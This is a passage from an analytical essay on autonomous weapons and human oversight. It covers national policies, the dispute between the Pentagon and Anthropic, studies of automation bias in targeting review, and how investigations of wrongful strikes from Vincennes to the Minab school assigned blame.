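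At the same talks, Russia has said that people should keep control of these weapons, but that each state should decide what form the control takes. In 2022 it also said there that its defence ministry had adopted a concept for using AI in weapons. None of this commits Russia to a review or test that an outsider could check. Ukrainian intelligence reported that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly select and attack targets with no link to an operator. Ukraine has an interest in how people see Russian weapons, but if the report is accurate, Russia's idea of "control" allows a weapon to attack without a human in the loop.

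No comparable national directive is public for Israel or Ukraine. Israeli diplomats have said in Geneva that human judgment will always be part of using such weapons, but Israel has not published the internal rules that would show how. For Ukraine, the best public evidence is what its forces have done. Just Security reports that in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust course, identify targets and detonate by themselves after losing the signal. The Pentagon might well call such drones semi-autonomous. However, one operation does not establish a rule, and heavy jamming gives Ukraine a strong reason to let its drones do more without an operator.

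### The revision that has not appeared

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to revise the American directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without releasing the text. Until a new version is public, nobody outside the government can compare it with the 2023 version.

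The president's memorandum requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to make sure through rigorous testing that AI systems are reliable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which a commander could arguably do by recalling the munitions after the first bad strike. The memorandum does not include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its section on accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but does not deal with wrongful strikes.

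Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that month to ask how the Pentagon would mitigate the risks of a hasty update if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. His questions became more pressing in September, when Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by October 2027 and to "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned forces (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A command with that mission will want quick approvals, and the directive determines how quickly they can be granted.

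The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so they should learn even of a secret revision. The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision lets the committees block a revision, and a future secretary could rewrite or cancel the directive just as easily.

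The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the 2027 defence act would write the human-judgment standard and the senior reviews into law. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and it does not oppose autonomous weapons. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which appears to be that bill, opens by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable.

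Some of the committee's requirements would nonetheless be stricter than the directive. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have a fail-safe for manual control. Read literally, this might rule out a munition that keeps searching for targets after losing its radio link, a type of weapon the directive lets senior officials approve. Weapons would also have to record their target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These two provisions would probably do more for accountability than the general language about "ultimate human responsibility", because an investigator could learn what the munition had classified the drilling truck as, and whether the same error had occurred with other munitions. Congress had not enacted any of these requirements by early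 December 2026.

### When a supplier sets the limit

At least one company has also tried to set rules for these weapons. In early 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the Pentagon wanted "full, unrestricted access" to the models. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies, except on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States.

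Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude, or any comparable model, in such a weapon, so the two sides were arguing about a future use.

The White House explained the government's reasons most fully in the June memorandum. It argued that soldiers need to be confident that their tools will work when they matter most, and that public trust in the military depends on an unbroken chain of command and accountability that starts with the democratic process. On this view, a company that can veto a military use has taken a decision that belongs to elected leaders and the officers under them.

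The dispute went to court after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The June memorandum then set a general policy that applies however Anthropic's case ends. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year. Many observers see that clause as a response to Anthropic, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations.

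The directive already assigns Anthropic's concern about reliability to testers and senior officials, so the disagreement was about who decides when a model is good enough. The company has a fair claim to be heard, because it probably knows more than its customer about how its models fail. But the government has the better claim to the final decision, because a company's executives do not answer to voters or to a court martial, and if they refuse, the Pentagon can look for a supplier with fewer scruples. A contractual ban would also have been a crude form of human oversight, because it would have kept Claude out of the valley munitions, but the army could still have used other software in them with nobody checking the individual strikes.

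The memorandum's restrictions on suppliers might help with the problem of changing software. No company may materially modify an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. If the Pentagon enforces this, a supplier cannot quietly replace the model that testers and lawyers examined with one they have never seen.

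## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A person who approves each target can prevent a wrong strike only by disagreeing with the software when it is wrong. Suppose the army stops using autonomous munitions in the valley and has the software send each possible launcher to an officer for approval. The officer may approve a strike on a drilling truck because the software labelled it a launcher. This is *automation bias*, accepting a machine's output without enough independent checking. The officer may also reject a real launcher out of distrust for software with a good record, which is called *algorithm aversion*.

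Automation bias can also lead people to miss a problem because the software raised no alert. An officer who looks only at what the software flags might approve a strike on a real launcher without learning that there is a clinic behind it. Most experiments measure only whether people follow the software's bad advice.

Automation bias and automation aversion have both cost lives. Misplaced reliance on automated settings contributed to the Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. The paper says the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

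### What pushes reviewers each way

Workload is the easiest pressure to measure. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025), people labelled objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or harmless, using a decision tree based on speed, altitude and similar facts. Anyone who follows the tree correctly catches 87% of hostile objects and mislabels 4.6% of harmless ones. Participants took 9 to 15 seconds per object and had between 6 and 15 objects to label in each two-minute round. Their accuracy fell as the number of objects rose.

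A simple model fitted the results fairly well. It assumes that people label about ten objects properly and the rest get random labels, which the system assigned to any objects participants did not reach. Under this model, someone with 15 objects catches about 75% of the hostile ones and mislabels about 20% of the harmless ones. The real effect of overload may be worse, since the researchers discarded the data of 10 of their 28 participants for finishing too few tasks. An overloaded officer can also accept whatever the software proposes, which is easier than choosing labels at random.

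People check a machine less carefully when it has a good record. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people make more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. As software improves and makes fewer mistakes, reviewers may therefore become less likely to catch those that remain.

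People may also reject an accurate system after one visible failure, according to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of research from several fields. For example, an officer who approved a strike on a supposed launcher that turned out to be a drilling truck may then refuse strikes on three real launchers.

Interface design can encourage either error. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* argues that when software for detecting AI-written essays shows a score such as "AI content: 87%", the number looks precise enough to anchor a teacher's judgement before the teacher has read the essay closely. A label such as "Launcher: 87%" could easily do the same to an officer. Adding an explanation does not reliably prevent this. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a long explanation can overload people and push them back towards accepting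 the answer. But when there are too many warnings, people start to ignore them.

### Experiments with military tasks

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

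People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The rate was about 3.5 percentage points higher in harder rounds, which gave people less time or hid more of the aircraft. Some changes may have corrected mistakes, so these figures don't measure how often the advice misled people.

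In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 West Point cadets, focusing on bad advice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture could settle the question, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told it was still in testing (4.6%), while the description made little difference to the public.

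This is encouraging, and West Point's teaching about AI may be part of the reason. But the cadets took the survey about three years after the public did, and they were volunteers earning a little course credit, not officers at war.

The paper's figure for distrust is harder to accept. It reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds where the AI's answer differed from the participant's. But the 516 rounds it counts for the cadets are almost exactly the number one would expect if it had counted all their easier rounds with AI advice. If the total does include rounds where the two answers agreed, many of the "rejections" are just participants keeping an answer that was already right.

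*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. In two experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, people watched eight images flash past, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to identify it as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. After their first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second, although the robot had told participants that it could be wrong.

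Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting. The two rates are not strictly comparable, but the contrast with the cadets is still informative. The cadets could check a picture against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a mark that had vanished, and so had nothing to check when the robot disagreed. An officer who sees a label and a score but not the underlying intelligence is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

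Some of a reviewer's decisions have no answer to check against. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, then asked them to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, which here meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed it again. The robot and the human had almost the same influence. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Judging proportionality requires a similar weighing of lives, and an officer who checks a target carefully may still defer to the software on how many civilian deaths to accept.

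### Which remedies work?

A common proposal is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this and still reversed most of their answers when the robot's answer differed, whereas the cadets, who also answered first, mostly kept theirs. Answering first probably helps only if the reviewer has evidence to go back to.

A forced delay might give people time to look for themselves. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), which the British defence ministry's research laboratory funded, is the closest test. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched a dim landscape from a drone and had about two and a half seconds to classify each object. A coloured marker showed the AI's classification at once in some blocks of trials and about a second later in others. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50% of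 the time with instant advice and 61% with delayed advice.

The researchers also combined individual answers into simulated teams. When the AI's advice was wrong, teams of eight were 74% accurate if the advice came instantly and 100% accurate if it was delayed. This suggests that extra reviewers add much less when they all receive the same bad advice before forming a view. The delayed AI was also more accurate overall, at 90% against 78%, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. At those rates, each person saw only about 15 wrong suggestions in the delayed blocks. The millions of simulated team decisions all come from the same 17 people, who never discussed a target with one another.

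The evidence that warnings help is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a benefit for people who classified tissue samples with a biased AI. But Baker's participants knew that the AI was imperfect, and a wrong suggestion still cut their accuracy sharply. Judging by the cadets' response, telling people how well engineers have tested a particular system may be more useful than a general warning, but only if the description is true.

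Another approach is to have the software refer only the objects for which human judgement would most reduce the expected loss from errors. Kaza and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, and it produced clearly better results than referring objects at random, though with only 14 usable participants. In a weapon, nobody would review the targets about which the software was most confident, so the weapon would engage them autonomously, including any that the software had misclassified.

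None of these studies tested experienced targeting staff on a real system, so while they are good evidence that people can defer to bad advice, they are a poor guide to how often a trained targeting cell does so.

### Lavender

The best-known claims about human review in wartime concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call reported that officers relied on it to choose people to bomb. Their sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, according to SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024). The Guardian, which also had the officers' accounts, reported that Lavender had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets, a figure UPI (2024) repeated.

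In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The article says that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or check why the machine had selected each person, although the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were errors. If both the 10% and the 37,000 are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though these figures don't show how many of them the army attacked.

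The military denied this account. The Washington Times (2024) reported its statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military as calling Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The military said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. According to Space War, a spokesman added that analysts must examine each target independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it.

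These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military mostly described what its rules require, while the officers described what they said happened in practice. A rule requiring independent examination does not show that anyone spent more than 20 seconds on it. But the 20-second figure is one officer's description of their own habit, and it does not show how much work other people had already done on the file. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect". They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. There appears to be no public record of review times or rejection rates that would settle the matter.

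On either version, the problem is hard to explain by automation bias alone. If commanders told officers to adopt the lists or accepted a known error rate, officers who approved targets quickly were doing what their superiors wanted, and an investigator should look first at whoever set the policy. Confirming that a target is male also would not reveal that the database had linked the wrong man to Hamas.

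### What review changes

An invented example shows how much depends on the quality of review. Software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The army strikes every target its reviewers approve.

| Type of review | Wrong targets struck | Right targets struck | Right targets rejected | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% |
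| Quick: catches 10 errors, rejects 9 right targets | 90 | 891 | 9 | 9.2% |
| Careful: catches 60 errors, rejects 90 right targets | 40 | 810 | 90 | 4.7% |
| Distrustful: catches 60 errors, rejects 405 right targets | 40 | 495 | 405 | 7.5% |
| Every tenth file rejected unread | 90 | 810 | 90 | 10% |
| Two careful reviewers, either of whom can reject | 16 | 729 | 171 | 2.1% |

Careful review prevents 50 more wrong strikes than quick review, but it also rejects 81 more real targets. If those targets are rocket launchers, some will fire on the base before anyone finds them again. Others will be found the next day, when the intelligence is better. The harm from a rejection therefore depends on the target, and it is probably smaller for a warehouse than for a launcher about to fire.

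Rejecting every tenth file unread catches as many errors as the quick reviewers do, so an army that counts only the errors its reviewers catch could mistake arbitrary rejection for real review. It also needs to count how many correctly identified targets they reject.

The last row assumes that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they both work from the same detection.

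Careful review also takes time. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take 167 hours, or a day's work for about 21 officers. Kahn and colleagues report that a US unit using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. An army that uses all the gains from such software to cut staff and strike faster will not have 21 officers to spare for review.

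### When a signature is a real check

Human approval is a real check if the reviewer can tell when the software is wrong and can reject the target. To do that, the reviewer needs evidence independent of the software's conclusion and enough time to examine it. The reviewer also needs superiors who accept rejections, because an officer who has to justify every refusal but no approvals will tend to approve.

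Reviewers who approve nearly every nomination may still be checking carefully. If only one nomination in a hundred is wrong, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. A better test is to add deliberate errors to the queue during exercises and count how many the reviewers reject. *The extended hollowed mind*, a paper on AI and human knowledge, proposes this "override rate on seeded errors" as a research measure, along with the time people spend verifying. An army could use both measures, as long as it ensured that no planted target could reach a weapon.

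When reviewers see only the software's verdict, or have orders to accept it, their signature just records a decision somebody else has made. It may still show an investigator who was on duty, but it can also direct blame at an officer who had little chance of catching the error. Critics call this position a "moral crumple zone". *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* argues that human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate in such systems, so an inquiry should cover the whole arrangement and not just the last person to approve the strike.

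Some reviews can be quick. Kaza's participants needed only 9 to 15 seconds to apply a clear rule to facts on a screen. A quick look may be enough for a launcher with its rails raised in an empty field, particularly if other people have already confirmed what it is and checked the surroundings. Waiting can make the decision worse, because the launcher may drive into a village while the officer is reading the file. But 20 seconds is very little time to establish that a man in an apartment belongs to an armed group, because nothing in a picture of him would show it.

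## Who has answered when strikes went wrong?

The few wrongful strikes that governments have examined in public give some idea of what may happen after reviewers miss an error and the wrong people die. Five of these cases predate the recent use of AI in targeting, and only the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began with a software error. In the others, people misread correct data, gave a machine wrong data, or misjudged what they were looking at.

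### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that Iranian military jets also used. An operator picked up a military transponder code, probably from another aircraft on the ground there, and the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Some of the crew then reported that it was descending towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers gave permission to fire about seven minutes after takeoff.

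Investigators could establish the cause because the ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's inquiry, found that the airliner had climbed steadily and sent a civilian code. Kahn and colleagues go slightly further, saying that the system identified the plane as civilian. Aegis had the right data, but the crew had to work out what the plane was, and the large screens in front of the captain did not show its altitude. The inquiry attributed the crew's misreading largely to stress and their expectation of an attack. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci turned down a proposed letter of censure for one officer, and the navy punished nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability.

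The Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire with or without an operator's approval. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification.

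Ten days later another Patriot unit shot down an American Hornet fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", but the system was in automatic mode and launched without a command to fire.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and criticised the crew's training and the battery's poor communications. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the army had trained operators to trust the software, and recommended giving them more control. The Defense Science Board also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a theatre with some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was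 likely to kill somebody, as in the example of the civilian trucks. There is no public record of anyone being punished for either shootdown.

### Kunduz, Tehran and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for a building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off in a hurry without loading the list of protected sites, and a failed data link kept them from receiving it in flight. After the aircraft moved to avoid a suspected missile, their coordinates pointed its sensors to an empty field, so they chose a nearby building, the hospital, that seemed to fit a verbal description of the target. When the gunship returned to its usual orbit, the aiming system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the hospital,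 overriding correct information from their equipment as the crew of the Vincennes had.

The US military's own investigation found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands, retraining and removal from command, but brought no criminal charges. The army paid about $6,000 for each person killed. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an independent international inquiry, but none took place.

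On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied this for three days. Its investigators later reported that the unit's crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar. This left the radar off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving the airport seemed to be coming from another direction. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without the required permission.

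A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open. The team had no access to the launcher or its crew, so it could not test the story about the radar. In 2023 a military court in Tehran sentenced the unit's commander to 13 years in prison and nine others to shorter terms. Many of the victims' relatives rejected the trial, partly because no one senior was tried. Iran offered $150,000 for each victim.

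As far as anyone has shown, the errors that led to the Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 were all human. American analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing a suicide bombing. Ahmadi worked for an aid organisation, and the containers that looked suspicious to them when he loaded them probably held water. A drone crew fired one missile, which killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike until reporters had reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security camera footage and interviews with his colleagues.

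The air force's inspector general then reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He found that the drone's video showed a child two minutes before the launch, but he thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He concluded that nobody had broken the law. The Pentagon punished no one and promised payments to the relatives.

### Two drones in Ukraine

The first reported killing near Bakhmut shows how little may be left to investigate, though it was not a strike gone wrong, since the dead were soldiers at the front. In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy describes a test in 2024. Ten quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator Mode", with no video feed and no link to an operator, to search for targets and attack them. Operators later sent piloted drones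 over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The evidence for this is one man's account and an inference from the aftermath. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to advertise what such drones can do, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test, as Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). But the admission is awkward, because Ukraine reportedly forbids drones to make the final attack on people without a human. The test probably happened, but there has been no public inquiry, and nobody outside the project can check how the software classified the men or whether they were trying to surrender.

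The second case is better documented. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) treats these as the first such deaths that Ukraine has documented. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, sets out the evidence that nobody was flying the drones:

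- They carried cameras but no antennas for talking to an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars each.
- The minicomputer's memory was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation.
- Ukrainian experts said the code also showed what kinds of targets the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

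The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that the drone had no operator at the end of its flight. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either, so the claim that this one chose its own target depends on the code, and the experts who read it come from a country at war with Russia. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. It therefore seems likely that the drone chose its own target, though no neutral investigator has confirmed it.

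Even on the Ukrainian account, the drone's choice was narrow. An operator sent it to a particular place, probably the petrol station, and the software was to pick a target there, such as a propane tank. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, the drone crashed, and the software did not mistake three people for a propane tank.

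Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended those deaths, given that the operators had chosen "a target category, not a victim". The question is fair, but it leaves out the decision to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, where civilians were likely to be. Investigators could examine that decision without knowing anything about the minicomputer. Russia is not known to have held an inquiry, punished anyone or paid the families.

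### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent, but other reports give somewhat lower figures. Just Security calls it the largest civilian death toll of any single American attack since 1991. The Pentagon has investigated but, as of early December, does not appear to have published its report, so what follows comes mostly from officials who spoke to journalists.

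The first failure was in a database, where American intelligence still listed the school as a military building. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, it had been inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, the analyst recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

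Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets beforehand, but nobody has said publicly whether it asked for "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

AI played a part in the wider campaign. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows that software proposed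 the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether it had, and there is still no public answer.

Early reports played down the software's role. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. In September, American media reported that the Pentagon's investigators had blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of those reports, says that some Central Command staff had relied on AI in that they expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

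These accounts are fairly consistent. People left a wrong entry in the database, and other people assumed that software would detect it. A missing alert can cause this kind of automation bias. Maven may have worked as Palantir designed it, in which case the fault was that nobody had made sure a check for such errors existed.

No public finding traces a death in the American strikes on Iran to a software malfunction or a machine's misidentification of a target. That could change when the full report appears. The best-documented deaths from a misclassification by a weapon's software are still those of the three airmen killed by Patriot missiles in 2003.

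No one has publicly answered for the strike that hit the school either. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to 凤凰网. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported that the government had still not directly accepted blame by July. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the delay since then was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years.

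In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators demanded the complete investigation and a version fit for public release by 20 July. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would stay unpublished until after the November elections, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Senate's defence bill would freeze most of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over the report. When a reporter asked President Trump whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, he answered, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty," according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*.

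### Who paid, and who was punished

| Case | Where the error began | Punishment | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 (1988) | Crew misread correct data | None | $61.8 million to families |
| Patriot shootdowns (2003) | Software misclassified aircraft | None on record | None on record |
| Kunduz hospital (2015) | Crew chose the wrong building | 16 people, no criminal charges | About $6,000 per death |
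| Flight 752 (2020) | Crew left a radar misaligned | 10 people, up to 13 years in prison | $150,000 per victim offered |
| Kabul (2021) | Analysts misread a man's movements | None | Promised |
| Near Bakhmut (2024) | No known error | None | None |
| Zaporizhzhia (2026) | Drone apparently failed to clear a building | None known | None known |
| Minab school (2026) | People left a database entry uncorrected | None announced | None announced |

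Whether somebody broke a definite rule seems to matter more than automation in explaining who was punished. The crew in Tehran fired without permission, and the Americans at Kunduz violated their rules of engagement. The Vincennes and Patriot crews, who went unpunished, mostly did what their orders and training allowed. The inspector general said much the same of the analysts and drone crew behind the Kabul strike, and the Pentagon punished none of them even though they had no known help from AI. Eight cases are too few to prove this, and an Iranian military court may have had other reasons for convicting junior people.

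If the pattern is real, it matters for automated targeting. Crews whose army trained them to trust the software have a good defence when the software is wrong. Likewise, a commander who skips an optional check of the intelligence behind a target has broken no rule. The responsibility then lies with whoever wrote the procedure, and few of these investigations led to consequences for such people.

### What an inquiry needs

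If one of the loitering munitions in the valley killed a farmer in a drilling truck, an investigator would need four kinds of record to find out why.

The sensor data show what the munition had in view and how the software classified it. Without them, the investigator cannot tell whether the software misclassified the target, the lens was cracked or the munition crashed. In 1988, investigators could check the Aegis tapes against the accounts of several crew members who sincerely remembered a descending plane. Those tapes were on a warship, which survives launching a missile, whereas a loitering munition is destroyed in its own strike.

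The record has to include the software version, because an investigator who tests a retrained version could find that it recognises drilling trucks correctly and wrongly conclude that the software was not at fault. It also has to include the settings, above all the target profile and the confidence level required for a match.

**Operator actions** include the area and hours the operator entered, any warnings on the screen, and any attempt to recall the munitions. For a system like Maven, the equivalent is a log of which files each person opened and the age of the images in them. Such a log could probably show whether anyone at Central Command looked at a recent image of the school.

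Approvals show who accepted the risk and what they had been told about it. They should cover the test reports and legal review as well as the launch order, since the important decision may have been made months before the launch.

The explosion usually destroys the munition's sensor record, but the unit can easily keep an exact copy of the software, settings and orders from before launch. Investigators could then run the same software on pictures of similar trucks to see how often it errs, though they would still not know what this munition's sensors had recorded. The munition could send a last image before impact, but the radio signal may reveal the munition to the enemy, and jamming may block the signal. Mako warns that drones without a data link may leave neither operator logs nor video. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned as much as they did because some drones failed to explode and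 their memory was not encrypted.

Armed forces have a sound reason to encrypt target profiles, since an enemy who recovers one can learn to evade it. But the weapon's owner could still keep a readable copy at home. The draft Senate bill would address that part of the problem by requiring American weapons to record their targeting data. Negotiators at the United Nations, however, have removed a reference to traceability from their own draft.

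An army can still use a classified log to discipline an officer or fix its database, whereas a log that burned with the munition is useless. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the army has done either. Reporters could check in Kabul because the evidence was accessible: a car, some cameras, and colleagues who knew what the driver had been carrying. They could not have reconstructed a confidence score from such evidence.

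## Can anyone be convicted for a machine's error?

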